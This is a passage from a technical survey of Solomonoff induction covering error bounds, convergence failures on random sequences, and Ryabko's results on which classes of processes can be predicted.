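The theorem also limits how often M's probabilities are far off. Each round in which M's probability for a 1 is wrong by more than ε adds more than ε² to Solomonoff's sum. For a source of 200 bits, that sum is at most 69.3, so the expected number of rounds with an error above 0.1 is at most 69.3/0.01, or about 6,930.

We may also want to know how many symbols a forecaster gets wrong. Convergence of the probabilities does not settle this directly, because a forecast of 0.499 and a true probability of 0.501 lead to opposite guesses. Suppose one forecaster always guesses the symbol to which M gives more probability, while an informed forecaster does the same with μ. Let E_M and E_μ be their expected numbers of errors in the first n rounds. Hutter proved that

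E_M − E_μ ≤ Rₙ + √(4E_μRₙ + Rₙ²) ≤ 2Rₙ + 2√(E_μRₙ).

On a deterministic sequence, the informed forecaster makes no errors, so E_μ is zero and the bound becomes 2K(μ) ln 2, or about 1.4 times the length of the shortest program for the sequence. If the shortest program for the doubling blocks has 200 bits, the forecaster who uses M makes at most about 277 errors over infinitely many blocks.

A simpler calculation gives the same figure. Let the shortfall in round t be 1 − M(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the true next symbol. If M gives that symbol probability p, the shortfall is 1 − p, which is never more than −ln p. The shortfalls therefore add up to at most −ln M(x₁…xₙ), which is at most 200 ln 2, or about 138.6. The forecaster can be wrong only when the shortfall is at least one half, which can happen at most 277 times.

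Counting how often M(x₁…xₙ) halves lowers the error bound from 277 to 200. Whenever the forecaster is wrong, M gave the true symbol a probability of at most half, so M(x₁…xₙ) falls by at least half. It starts at 1 and can never fall below 2⁻²⁰⁰, the contribution of the 200-bit program, so the forecaster can make at most 200 errors. The general theorem gives a larger bound because it also has to cover random sources.

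No method could do much better on every sequence. There are 2²⁰⁰ binary sequences that begin with 200 arbitrary symbols and continue with 0s, and any deterministic forecaster will guess wrong in all of the first 200 rounds on one of them. Hutter uses a combinatorial argument of this kind to show that the error bound must be rather tight when all candidates have equal weights.

On the doubling blocks, the rule that predicts the majority symbol so far makes its 278th error in round 619. The rule that always predicts a repeat of the last symbol makes one error per block, so it reaches 278 errors only after more than 10⁸³ symbols. In this example, the bound is informative for comparing M with the majority rule, but it gives no practical reason to prefer M to the repeat rule.

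For random sources, the general bound allows the excess to grow with the square root of the informed forecaster's errors. In the noisy doubling blocks, the more likely symbol appears with probability 0.9, and we again assume a weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰. In a million rounds, the informed forecaster makes about 100,000 errors, and the bound allows M about 7,590 more. In a billion rounds, it allows about 236,000 more, which is only 0.24 per cent of the informed forecaster's 100 million. The ratio of the two error counts converges to 1.

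Here too, a direct count gives a much better bound. When M assigns the less likely symbol the higher probability, the forecaster's chance of error rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so the round adds 0.8 to the expected errors. But rₜ is then at least 0.368, the value calculated above for y = 0.9 and z = 0.5. The expected sum of all the rₜ is at most 138.6, so the expected number of such rounds is at most 377, and the expected excess over all rounds is at most about 301 errors. In general, if the true probabilities always differ from one half by at least ε, the expected excess is at most K(μ) ln 2 divided by ε. The square-root growth comes only from rounds where the two symbols are almost equally likely.

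### Losses, bets and rare events

Not all mistakes cost the same. Hutter gives the example of someone who uses a weather forecast to decide between an umbrella and sunglasses. Suppose the loss in each round lies between 0 and 1, and a forecaster chooses whatever minimises the expected loss according to M. If L_M and L_μ are the expected total losses of this forecaster and an informed one, then

√L_M ≤ √L_μ + √(2K(μ) ln 2).

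For a 200-bit source, the last term is about 16.7. If the informed forecaster loses 10,000 in total, the other loses at most about 13,600, and if the informed forecaster loses a million, the other loses at most about 1,034,000. The bound assumes that the choices do not affect the data. This is true of carrying an umbrella, which does not change the weather, but the bound does not apply to the many decisions that change what happens next.

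The same paper proves that if an informed bettor can make an average profit, a bettor who relies on M will eventually make one too, and it gives a limit on how long this takes. Suppose both can stake a dollar at even odds on each symbol of the noisy doubling blocks. The informed bettor gains 80 cents a round on average, and by Hutter's formula the bettor using M is ahead, in expectation, after at most about 3,500 bets.

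The proof of the loss bound measures error by the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities:

hₜ = Σₐ ( √M(a | x₁…xₜ₋₁) − √μ(a | x₁…xₜ₋₁) )².

The expected sum of these distances is also at most ln(1/w). Hutter cites a refinement for single runs, in which the chance that the sum exceeds ln(1/w) by more than b is at most e^(−b/2). For a 200-bit source, the sum exceeds 159 in fewer than one run in 20,000.

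Taking square roots magnifies differences between small probabilities, so this version of the bound gives some information about unlikely symbols. Along the observed sequence, the ratio of M's probability for the actual next symbol to that symbol's true probability converges to 1, even if the true probability goes to zero. The ratio need not converge to 1 for symbols that do not occur.

Hutter illustrates this with a mixture of two sources. In round t, the true source gives a 1 with probability 1/(2t³) and the other source gives it with probability 1/(2t²). Suppose that only 0s appear, which has positive probability under both sources. The mixture's probability for a 1 and the true probability both go to zero, so the difference between them vanishes, but the mixture's probability is too high by a factor that grows in proportion to t. A vanishing difference may not be enough for someone who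 needs to know how rare a disaster is.

### Fast and slow convergence

M's total error is finite and proportional to the complexity of the source, so in that sense it learns quickly. But its error on individual rounds can shrink extremely slowly. On a computable sequence, given any computable function that goes to zero, the probability M assigns to wrong next symbols is at least as large as that function in infinitely many rounds.

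The reason is that M has to leave room for sequences that follow the pattern up to round n and then break it. A program for such a sequence needs the program for the pattern, a description of the number n and a few instructions, so its length is K(n) plus a constant. M therefore gives the wrong symbol in round n a probability of at least

c · 2^(−K(n)),

where the constant c > 0 does not depend on n. For the sequence 1111…, Hutter also proves an upper bound of the same size, so the doubt equals 2^(−K(n)) up to a constant factor.

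For most n, K(n) is at least log₂ n, and the doubt is then at most of the order of 1/n, much like that of Laplace's rule on the same data. But some large numbers have very short descriptions. To describe 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, a program needs little more than the number 20. The doubt therefore jumps at such rounds. In Hutter's example, M gives a higher probability to the sun failing to rise on day 2²⁰ than on a comparable random day. He finds this odd but not completely absurd, since people expected major software failures on 1 January 2000. He adds that we often don't know when a sequence started, and averaging over the possible starting points smooths out the jumps. Each of the doubling blocks begins at a power of two, so the symbol changes at rounds where the doubt jumps.

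Because of these jumps, no computable function f that falls towards zero can bound M's doubt. For each k, let nₖ be the first round in which f is below 4^(−k). A program can find nₖ from k, so K(nₖ) is at most K(k) plus a constant, and K(k) is at most 2 log₂ k plus a constant. M's doubt in round nₖ is therefore at least some constant divided by k². For large k, this is far more than 4^(−k), so the doubt exceeds f in infinitely many rounds.

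The total can still be finite because such rounds are rare. The numbers 2^(−K(n)) sum to at most 1 over all n, so only a few can be large. Between the jumps, M can assign the next symbol a probability close to 1 for very long periods.

### Why the bound gives no date

The theorem limits the total error but not when it occurs. Suppose a source prints 0s for a trillion rounds and then the binary digits of π. A short program can do this, so a forecaster using M will make few errors in total. But most of them come after the trillionth round, following a nearly perfect record with no sign of the coming change.

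Hutter corrects a textbook's claim that the expected squared error in round t must go to zero faster than 1/t because the errors have a finite sum. That would follow if the error never increased from one round to the next, but it can increase.

We cannot even compute a deadline for the last error from the length of the program. Take a program q of L bits that eventually halts, and the sequence that has a 0 for each step q runs and 1s after that. The program for this sequence is only a constant number of bits longer than q. After enough 0s, M gives a high probability to another 0, so if q runs for long enough, the forecaster makes an error when q halts. The longest running time of any halting program of L bits grows faster than every computable function of L, because otherwise we could decide whether a program halts by running it for a computable number of steps. The last error can therefore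 come later than any computable deadline, although the number of errors is at most about L.

An observer also does not know how many errors are still to come, because μ is unknown and K(μ) is not computable. The theorem does not guarantee that the next prediction will be right, even after a billion correct ones in a row.

Symmetry makes it possible to bound the error in each individual round. If the source is a coin with a computable bias θ, and the mixture contains only such coins, with weights 2^(−K(θ)), then Hutter shows that the expected squared Hellinger distance in round n is at most a constant times K(θ)/n. Dominance can replace symmetry in the proof of convergence, but it does not give this kind of bound for each round, which depends on all tosses being alike.

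For general computable sources, the nearest equivalent is a bound on the error that remains after n symbols. In work with Alexey Chernov, Hutter showed that the expected sum of all later squared Hellinger distances is at most

(K(μ | x₁…xₙ) + K(n)) ln 2

plus a constant. Here K(μ | x₁…xₙ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ when it can read the data so far. Hutter's example is a source that shows the same picture again and again, where the picture takes a million bits to describe. The original bound allows for hundreds of thousands of errors, which is useless, because anyone would expect the same picture after seeing it a few times. After the first picture, the new bound is only a small constant, since a program that can read the picture needs only the instruction to repeat it. This explains why a complex source can be easy to learn, but it still does not provide a date,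 because the conditional complexity is not computable either.

### Forecasts further ahead

The results so far cover only predictions of the next symbol, but for a deterministic sequence, a short argument extends them to the entire future. M(x₁…xₙ) never increases as n grows and never falls below w, so it converges to some positive number m. The probability M gives to the symbols from round t to round n, given the earlier ones, is M(x₁…xₙ)/M(x₁…xₜ₋₁). As t and n both go to infinity, this ratio converges to m/m = 1. On the doubling blocks, M eventually gives a probability close to 1 to the correct continuation for the next million symbols, or the next million blocks.

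For random sources, we can use the relative entropy again. By the chain rule, the relative entropy for the next k symbols is the expected sum of the next k one-step terms. The expected sum of all terms from round t onwards goes to zero as t grows, because the complete sum is finite. This sum includes the next k terms however large k is, so the forecaster can look further ahead as time goes on, without any limit on the horizon. Hutter notes that this matters when feedback is delayed, as when someone forecasts the weather a week ahead and learns the outcome only then.

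The normalised form of M merges strongly with every computable source, so its probabilities become accurate even for events that depend on the whole infinite future. On the doubling blocks, for example, its probability that the share of 1s will never converge approaches 1.

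## Sequences and histories on which convergence can fail (2003 to 2026)

Solomonoff's theorem allows M to fail on some sequences, as long as the source μ gives the set of all of them probability zero, and some of these exceptions are unavoidable. For example, a fair coin could land 0 forever. On that sequence M's probability for the next 0 converges to 1, because a short program prints the sequence, while the coin's probability stays at one half. This is hardly a flaw in M, since nobody who saw a million 0s in a row would still believe the coin was fair. In the 1990s the standard textbook on the subject wrongly stated that all exceptions are of this kind, sequences too regular to be typical of the source.

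### Impossible histories and symbols that do not occur

The theorem also guarantees nothing after a finite history to which μ gives probability zero. The doubling blocks never start with 11, so μ(11) = 0, and the source's conditional probability for the third symbol given 11 would be 0/0. Hutter and Muchnik (2006), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, leave such histories out of their averages. M gives every finite sequence positive probability, so it still makes a prediction after 11, but there is no true value to compare it with.

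This gap does not harm a passive forecaster. 11 never occurs if the doubling blocks are the source. If it does occur, another source produced the data, and the theorem applies to that source if it is computable. The gap is more serious for an agent, because its own choices can keep a history from ever occurring.

Even after a history that does occur, the ratio M/μ converges to 1 with probability 1 only for the symbol that comes next, and may not converge for the alternatives. The earlier example of a diverging ratio used a mixture of two sources, and Hutter and Muchnik show that the ratio can also diverge for M. Their source gives a 1 with probability 1/(2n³) in round n, so it prints 0s forever with probability about 0.45. On that sequence, M's probability for a 1 in round n is again 2^(−K(n)) up to a constant factor, which is at least a constant times 1/n². The ratio for a 1 therefore grows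 at least in proportion to n.

### Martin-Löf randomness

Asking whether M converges on every typical sequence requires a definition of "typical", and the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf gave the standard one in 1966. A test is a program that lists, for each level n, finite openings whose total μ-probability is at most 2⁻ⁿ. A sequence fails the test if, at every level, it starts with one of the listed openings, and it is μ-random if it fails no test. For a fair coin, one test lists the opening made of n 0s at level n, and only the infinite sequence of 0s fails it. Random sequences satisfy the law of large numbers and every other statistical law that a program can test in this way.

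In 1973 Levin found an equivalent criterion that uses M itself. A sequence is μ-random if there is a constant c such that

M(x₁…xₙ) ≤ c · μ(x₁…xₙ) for all n.

If the data contain a computable regularity that μ does not capture, M's predictions eventually reflect it, and M/μ grows without limit. On 010101…, for example, M never falls below some fixed positive number, while the fair coin's probability halves in every round. The choice of universal prior affects only c, because any two universal priors stay within constant factors of each other. The μ-average of M/μ never exceeds 1, so the chance that the ratio ever exceeds c is at most 1/c. The set of random sequences therefore has μ-probability 1.

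For a deterministic source, the only random sequence is the one it produces, and M converges on that sequence. M can therefore fail to converge on a random sequence only if the source is stochastic.

### The gap in the published proof

Ming Li and Paul Vitányi stated in the 1997 edition of their textbook that M/μ for the next symbol converges to 1 on exactly the μ-random sequences. Hutter (2003) pointed out in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability* that the proof contains an unproven step. Along a random sequence, dominance keeps the ratio M(x₁…xₙ)/μ(x₁…xₙ) above a positive number, and Levin's criterion keeps it below c. If the ratio also had a limit, its successive values would become almost equal, and M's prediction for each new symbol would approach μ's. But a bounded ratio can oscillate forever. Doob's theorem gives a limit only with probability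 1, which again leaves exceptions.

In 1987, Vladimir Vovk had proved that if a sequence is random for two computable measures, the ratio of their predictions converges to 1. Every sequence satisfies Levin's criterion with M in place of μ, so the textbook's claim would follow from this result if M were computable. M is not computable, so Hutter declared the question open and offered a prize of 128 euros for an answer.

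He also suspected that M converges on some sequences that are not random. Laplace's rule is a simple example when treated as the source. It gives a run of n 0s the probability 1/(n + 1), which goes to zero as n grows, whereas M's probability for the run does not. The endless sequence of 0s is therefore not random for this source. Yet the probability that the next symbol is 0 converges to 1 under both M and Laplace's rule.

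### A universal prior that fails on a random sequence

Hutter and Muchnik (2004) showed in *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* that the predictions of some universal priors fail to converge to the true probabilities on a sequence that is random for a fair coin. Their construction is easiest to follow if we read an infinite sequence as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, so that 1000… stands for one half.

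1. Take any universal prior M and build a sequence α. In round n, add a 0 if M gives the sequence extended by 0 a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. Otherwise add a 1.
2. Let ν(x) be the fair-coin probability of all sequences that begin with x and are smaller than α.
3. Define a new prior M′ = (1/9)M + (8/9)ν.

The sequence α is random because M never assigns its first n symbols a probability above 2⁻ⁿ, the coin's probability. The proof is by induction. If the bound holds after n − 1 symbols, M assigns the two possible continuations at most 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ in total, so if the one ending in 0 gets more than 2⁻ⁿ, the one ending in 1 gets less.

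A program can approximate α from below, although no program can print it. The program carries out step 1 with its current lower bounds on M. As those bounds rise, it sometimes changes a 0 to a 1, which raises its estimate of α. The estimate of ν(x) rises too, so ν is computable from below. M′ is therefore also computable from below, and it is universal because it is never less than M/9.

Where α continues with 01, any sequence with a 1 in place of that 0 is larger than α, so ν gives the 0 probability 1. Because a 1 follows the 0, enough sequences lie below α for ν to give the history at least a quarter of its fair-coin probability. M gives the history at most its fair-coin probability. In units of that probability, ν contributes at least 8/9 · 1/4 = 2/9 to M′, and M contributes at most 1/9. M′ therefore gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3, although the correct value is 1/2. The pattern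 01 occurs at a quarter of all positions in a random sequence, so this error recurs forever, in at least a quarter of all rounds. Normalising M′ can only raise the 2/3, so it does not remove the error.

ν can be certain of so many symbols in a random sequence because its poor predictions of the 1s offset its successes on the 0s. For example, if α is replaced by 5/8, which is 101000… in binary, only a fifth of the numbers below 5/8 start with a 1. ν therefore gives the first symbol, 1, probability 1/5 and then the second symbol, 0, probability 1. It gives the pair 10 a probability of 1/5, which is less than the coin's 1/4.

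Hutter and Muchnik give a second proof in which an arbitrarily small admixture is enough to destroy convergence. But this proof shows only that either the original prior or the altered one fails, not which.

They also found a predictor, W, that succeeds on every random sequence of every computable source. Like M, W is a mixture over the list of all semimeasures computable from below, but it filters them first. A program extends each semimeasure to sequences of length n only once the probabilities computed for that length sum to more than 1 − 1/n. Proper measures always pass this test, while any other semimeasure fails at some length and contributes nothing to longer sequences. This removes ν, whose total probability α is less than 1.

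W still dominates every computable measure, so it keeps the probability-one guarantee. It is not universal, because it does not dominate every semimeasure computable from below. For the source at position k on the list, the bound on expected total error grows like k for W but only like ln k for M. Nobody has established how fast W converges on individual random sequences.

### Whether a better choice of prior would help

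The 2004 result left open whether a well-chosen universal prior could avoid the problem. In *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture*, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) proved that no universal mixture avoids it. Both earlier constructions, the weighted sum over Levin's list and the universal machine with random input, give universal mixtures. For each universal mixture, Lattimore and Hutter proved two results using Hutter and Muchnik's α.

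The easier result is that M's probabilities for 0 and 1 do not both converge to 1/2. One candidate on the list copies M, except that it gives a 1 no probability until it has verified that step 1 of the construction would add a 1. This candidate gives each symbol of α the same probability as M does, so it never loses weight. But wherever α has a 0, the candidate leaves the probability that M gives to a 1 unassigned. As a result, at every 0 from some point on, M's own two probabilities add up to less than 1 by at least a fixed amount, as if the sequence might stop there.

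Showing that M's probability for the actual next symbol also fails to converge to 1/2 is harder. Lattimore and Hutter argue by contradiction. If the probability did converge, a program could reconstruct α from two compressible sequences, one almost entirely 0s and the other with too many 1s. At some lengths, the combined description of these two sequences would be shorter than any description of α can be, because α is random.

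A positive answer could have given researchers a reason to prefer some universal machines to others. It still could for universal priors that are not mixtures, for which the question is open.

However, convergence fails only on rather special sequences. A program could print α if it had the answers to the halting problem, which asks which programs eventually stop. If Martin-Löf's tests are strengthened by giving them those answers too, α no longer passes. Sequences that pass the stronger tests are called 2-random. Kenshi Miyabe proved in 2011 that when the source is a fair coin, every universal prior converges on all 2-random sequences. A fair coin produces such a sequence with probability 1.

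The failure also occurs with sources other than fair coins. In *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Saarinen (2025) constructs a universal prior for each computable source whose next-symbol probabilities always stay between ε and 1 − ε, for some fixed ε > 0. Each prior fails on one of its source's random sequences. The noisy doubling blocks, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, meet the condition. Saarinen also extends Lattimore and Hutter's easier result to these sources.

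### Randomness as agreement among computable forecasters

Computable forecasters can converge on every random sequence. *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2026; first released in 2025) turns this into a new definition of randomness. The source μ is a computable measure that gives every finite sequence positive probability. The forecasters are all the computable measures ρ that also do so and whose total relative entropy from μ, averaged over histories, is finite. Huttegger and colleagues prove that a sequence is μ-random exactly when, for every such ρ, the relative entropies of the one-step forecasts along that sequence have a finite sum, which implies that ρ's forecasts merge with μ's.

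One direction of the proof uses the computability of μ and ρ, which lets a program calculate the error in each round and keep a running total. For each n, the program can list the openings on which this total exceeds 2ⁿ times its expected final value. Together these openings have probability at most 2⁻ⁿ, so they form a Martin-Löf test. A random sequence passes the test, so the total error on it is finite. The argument fails for M because no program can print rising lower bounds on M's predictions, and without them the openings with large errors need not form a test. M is also not a measure, and normalising it makes it one but leaves it incomputable.

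The theorem does cover narrower mixtures. A mixture of a fair coin and the noisy doubling blocks is computable and dominates both, so its predictions converge on every random sequence of either source. But by Putnam's argument, no computable mixture can do this for all computable sources. Huttegger and colleagues do not claim to have a universal prior, and they note that nobody has yet characterised, in terms of randomness, exactly which sequences M learns.

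### What the failures cost

These failures don't weaken guarantees that hold with probability one. Solomonoff's theorem and its error bounds hold for every universal prior, including M′, which was built to fail. Since M′ is never less than M/9, its bound on expected total error exceeds M's by at most ln 9, or about 2.2. If a coin generates the data, the chance of getting a sequence like α is zero.

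The failures matter more to someone who wants a guarantee without assuming that the data come from a chance process. M's predictions can fail to converge to μ's even when the data have every testable statistical property that μ implies, so the natural way to state a guarantee without probability, by requiring those properties instead, does not work for M. A forecaster could not detect the problem by inspecting the data, because every finite run of coin tosses is also the beginning of 2-random sequences on which M converges.

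### Sequences with only some predictable bits

Probability-one guarantees do not help when the data have no computable source. In the earlier example, every second bit copies the one before it and the other bits are arbitrary. Classification can have this form when the images follow no known distribution but their labels depend on them in a simple way. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter still listed as open the question of whether Solomonoff's method learns such patterns. Two years later, Lattimore and colleagues found that the answer depends on whether we normalise M.

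Their positive result concerns any computable rule that, after each history, either predicts the next bit or makes no prediction. If the rule predicts infinitely many bits of a sequence and is never wrong, the normalised prior's probability for those bits converges to 1, whatever the other bits are.

The proof compares the weight M gives the right next bit with the weight it gives the wrong one. If a program prints the history and then a bit that contradicts the rule, we can detect the contradiction and stop the program there. The wrong continuation x therefore gets no more than about the weight of the programs that print x and halt, which is about 2^(−K(x)). Changing the last bit of a sequence barely changes its complexity, so halting programs give the right continuation about the same weight. But M also includes the programs that print the right continuation and then carry on. By a theorem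 of Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky, the halting programs' share of M's total weight goes to zero along every infinite sequence, so the wrong bit's probability becomes negligible compared with the right one's.

Without normalisation, M can fail even on the copying rule, because it can give too much probability to the sequence stopping. For any number n, we can build a finite sequence z bit by bit. Whenever we find that M gives either continuation more than 2⁻ⁿ, we add the opposite bit. Each addition uses up more than 2⁻ⁿ of the total probability, so the process ends, and M then gives the two continuations of z at most 2¹⁻ⁿ between them. Yet M(z) is at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)), since a program can compute z from n alone. With n = 100, M(z) is at least a constant times 1/10,000, while the continuations share at most 2⁻⁹⁹, so almost all of M(z) goes to the sequence stopping at z.

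Lattimore and colleagues join such pieces into an infinite sequence and write every bit twice. On this sequence, M's probability for the copied bits does not converge to 1, although it always stays above some positive constant. Normalising does not change which bit has the higher probability under M, so a forecaster who only guesses the more likely bit eventually gets every copy right, with or without normalisation. The failure affects forecasters who need the probabilities themselves.

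No proof yet covers patterns that involve chance, such as bits that copy their predecessor 90 per cent of the time. There is also no bound on how many errors the normalised prior makes before it learns a rule. It is unknown whether the prior can learn from a rule that runs forever when the rule has no prediction to make, though Lattimore and colleagues suspect that it cannot.

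## Which classes of processes can be predicted at all (2006 to 2026)

The proof of Solomonoff's theorem uses the computability of the source only to guarantee that the source has a positive weight in the mixture. We can give every candidate in any countable list a positive weight, so a mixture over the list merges strongly with whichever candidate generates the data. For example, we could add a coin whose bias no program can compute to the list of computable sources, and give the coin a weight of one in a million. If the coin generated the data, the expected total relative entropy between its probabilities and the mixture's predictions would be at most ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8.

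For learning, the list must therefore be countable, but it need not be computable. Computability is one way to choose the list, and it also allows a program to print rising lower bounds for the mixture M. No program can do this for the mixture with the extra coin.

Some uncountable classes are also easy to predict. One example contains, for every θ between 0 and 1, a source whose first toss gives a 1 with probability θ and whose later tosses are fair. A predictor that always assigns probability one half to a 1 is correct for every source in this class from the second toss onwards.

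### Selecting one model instead of mixing

A forecaster can also pick a single candidate and use its predictions. The minimum description length principle selects the candidate that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data, which means minimising

K(ν) + log₂(1/ν(x)).

Hutter proved in 2009 that if the source belongs to the countable class, the selected candidate's forecasts merge strongly with the source's, with probability 1.

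The earlier mixture of a fair coin (weight 0.99) and the doubling blocks (weight 0.01) shows how selection differs from mixing. These weights correspond to descriptions of about 0.01 bits for the coin and 6.6 bits for the blocks. Each symbol that fits the block pattern adds one bit to the coin's total and nothing to the blocks' total, so a forecaster that selects the smaller total switches to the blocks after seven such symbols. It then gives the pattern's eighth symbol probability 1, while the mixture gives it only 0.782. If the data come from the coin, the first seven symbols fit the pattern with probability 1/128, and the forecaster then assigns probability 1 to a symbol whose true probability is 1/2.

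Such mistakes eventually stop mattering. The candidates far down the list have so little combined weight that, with probability close to 1, none of them is ever selected over the true source. That leaves finitely many other candidates. If the probability that one of these assigns to the data becomes negligible compared with the source's, the forecaster eventually stops selecting it. Otherwise its forecasts merge with the source's, so selecting it does no harm. Leike and Hutter showed in 2014 that the selection itself can keep changing forever.

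### Every coin at once

The coins of every fixed bias form a harder uncountable class. Laplace's rule merges weakly but not strongly with each of them, and *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* (Daniil Ryabko, 2009) shows that no predictor merges strongly with them all. Under the coin with bias θ, the share of 1s converges to θ with probability 1. Convergence to one bias excludes convergence to any other, so a predictor can give probability above 1/10 to fewer than ten of these events, above 1/100 to fewer than a hundred, and so on. It therefore gives positive probability to only countably many of them. For every other bias, the predictor gives the correct limit probability 0 whatever data it sees, while the coin gives it probability 1, so their disagreement stays at 1.

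*Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2019) shows that some predictor merges strongly with every source in a class if and only if the class has a countable subset that comes arbitrarily close to every member. The distance between two sources is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The sources with one unknown toss meet this condition, because two of them with first-toss probabilities θ and q are only |θ − q| apart, and the rational values of q come arbitrarily close to every θ. Two coins with different biases are always at distance 1, so no countable set of coins comes close to all the others, and the class of all coins fails the condition.

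### A coin with an incomputable bias

Only countably many coins have a computable bias, so M's list omits almost all coins. To see how M handles an omitted coin, suppose no program can even print guesses that converge to its bias θ. This is true of almost every number between 0 and 1.

M does not merge strongly with this coin, even when M is normalised. If it did, then after some history its probabilities for all future events would be within 0.1 of the coin's. The share of 1s in the coin's next million tosses is almost certain to be within 0.002 of θ, so M would give this event a probability of nearly 0.9 or more. We could then calculate θ from M's forecasts to within a few thousandths, and longer runs of tosses would give as many digits as we liked. A program can print guesses that converge to M's forecasts, so a program could also print guesses that converge to θ, but we chose θ so that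 no program can do this.

M still predicts the next toss well in almost every round. Every coin with a rational bias q is computable and has some positive weight w in M, so

Rₙ/n ≤ ln(1/w)/n + h(θ, q).

Here Rₙ is the expected total relative entropy after n tosses, and h(θ, q) is the relative entropy between single tosses of coins with biases θ and q. The first term vanishes as n grows, and we can make the second as small as we like by choosing q close to θ, so Rₙ/n goes to zero. Ryabko uses the same calculation to show that a mixture of coins with rational biases learns every coin in this average sense.

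Suppose the decimal expansion of θ begins 0.7312, and describing the coins with biases 0.7 and 0.73 takes 20 and 25 bits. The relative entropy per toss is about 0.0024 for the 0.7 coin and 0.000004 for the 0.73 coin. The 0.7 coin therefore gives the better bound for about the first 1,500 tosses, after which the 0.73 coin does. As the data accumulate, increasingly precise approximations give better bounds despite their longer descriptions.

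M's total relative entropy also stays within a constant of the ½ ln n for Laplace's rule, because that comparison holds for incomputable sources too. If Laplace's rule has a 20-bit description, the expected number of rounds in which M's probability for a 1 is off by more than 0.1 is at most about 1,000 in the first million and about 1,200 in the first billion. This bound allows infinitely many such rounds, but their share goes to zero.

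M learns the coin because it weakly dominates it. A predictor Q weakly dominates a source P if

(1/n) ln( P(x₁…xₙ)/Q(x₁…xₙ) ) → 0 with P-probability 1.

Unlike ordinary dominance, this allows the ratio Q(x₁…xₙ)/P(x₁…xₙ) to shrink to zero, as long as it shrinks more slowly than exponentially. When Q is M and P is any coin, the ratio is at least a constant divided by n + 1. A coin gives all sequences of length n with k 1s the same probability, which is at most 1 divided by the number of such sequences. Laplace's rule gives each of them 1/(n + 1) divided by that number, and M gives each at least a constant times as much, because M dominates Laplace's rule.

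Ehud Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky proved in 1996 that if Q weakly dominates P, the gap between their next-symbol forecasts, averaged over all rounds so far, goes to zero with P-probability 1. This would not hold if Q only had to give each sequence an exponentially shrinking fraction of its probability under P. A fair-coin predictor meets that weaker condition for any source, because it gives every binary sequence of length n probability 2⁻ⁿ, but it never learns from the data.

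Weak dominance cannot guarantee accuracy in every round, however slowly the fraction shrinks. Ryabko shows this with a source that outputs only 1s and a predictor that gives a 1 probability one, except in occasional rounds where it gives a 1 probability one half. If those rounds are the powers of two, the predictor's probability for the first n symbols falls only about as fast as 1/n, but its forecast is off by one half infinitely often.

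### If any predictor works, a mixture works

Countably many coins, those whose probability of heads is rational, are enough to learn every coin. Ryabko proved a similar result for any class of sources. If some predictor learns every source in the class, then so does a mixture over countably many members of that class. The class can be uncountable and needs no structure. The theorem holds both for strong merging and for learning on average, where Rₙ/n goes to zero.

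The proof for strong merging selects sources from the class one at a time. Suppose ρ merges strongly with every source μ in the class. Then for each μ, the ratio μ(x₁…xₙ)/ρ(x₁…xₙ) converges to a positive limit on a set of sequences that has probability 1 under μ and positive probability under ρ.

1. Choose a source whose set has nearly the largest ρ-probability available.
2. Choose a second source whose set adds nearly as much new ρ-probability as possible, and continue in this way.
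3. Mix the chosen sources with any positive weights.

Since ρ's total probability is 1, the additions must shrink to zero. No other source in the class can have a set that would add a fixed positive amount, because we would have chosen that source at some stage. So if an event has positive probability under any μ in the class, it has positive probability under at least one chosen source, and therefore under the mixture. By Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, the mixture merges strongly with every μ in the class.

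Ryabko handles learning on average by repeating the selection for each length n and combining the resulting mixtures. Any positive weight is enough for a source on the list, but a source that the list only approximates may need weights that fall slowly. Suppose candidate k prints k 0s and then 1s forever, while the true source prints only 0s. The true source is not on the list, although later candidates match it for longer. With weights 2^(−k), the mixture's probability for another 0 stays at one half. With weights proportional to 1/k², it is about 1 − 1/n after n 0s, so the mixture learns.

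These results show that if any predictor can learn a class of processes, some mixture can too. The proof starts from a predictor that already works, so it does not provide a way to find the right mixture.

*Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2016) extends the theorem to classes that no predictor can learn completely. One example is the class of coins whose bias changes abruptly at unknown times. If the changes are frequent enough, every predictor has an average error above zero on some of these coins, but some countable mixture achieves the smallest possible worst-case average error. The 2019 book adds a bound for finite data. For any class and any predictor ρ, there is a mixture over the class whose total relative entropy after n rounds exceeds ρ's by at most 8 ln n, plus smaller terms, on every source in the class. After a million rounds, 8 ln n is about 111.

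These guarantees hold only if the source belongs to the class. For some classes, one predictor does as well as the best member on any data, while every Bayesian mixture over the class falls behind by a fixed amount per round. Ryabko therefore advises forecasters to choose a class large enough to contain the source, even if this makes some error unavoidable. The class of computable sources is very large, but he points out in the book that learning them all is not the ultimate goal unless we believe that every probability in the world is computable.

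### Processes that a stationary predictor handles

The stationary sources are also an uncountable class. In 1988 Boris Ryabko constructed a predictor that learns all of them on average and showed that no predictor can learn them all in every round. A countable mixture also learns them on average, if its members are all the sources with rational probabilities whose next symbol depends only on the last k symbols, for some finite k.

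People often use stationary models for data they do not believe to be stationary, such as stock prices or text, hoping that the model will predict well enough. We might therefore want a predictor that learns every process that at least one stationary predictor learns. Ryabko and Ryabko (2015) prove in *Predicting the outcomes of every process…* that no such predictor exists.

Their proof constructs a stationary predictor for any infinite sequence x₁x₂x₃…. A machine has states 1, 2, 3 and so on, and prints xⱼ whenever it is in state j. From state j it moves to state j + 1 with probability j²/(j + 1)² and otherwise returns to state 1. The average time between visits to state 1 is finite, so choosing the starting state at random from a suitable distribution makes the output stationary. The machine then starts in state 1 with probability 6/π², or about 0.61.

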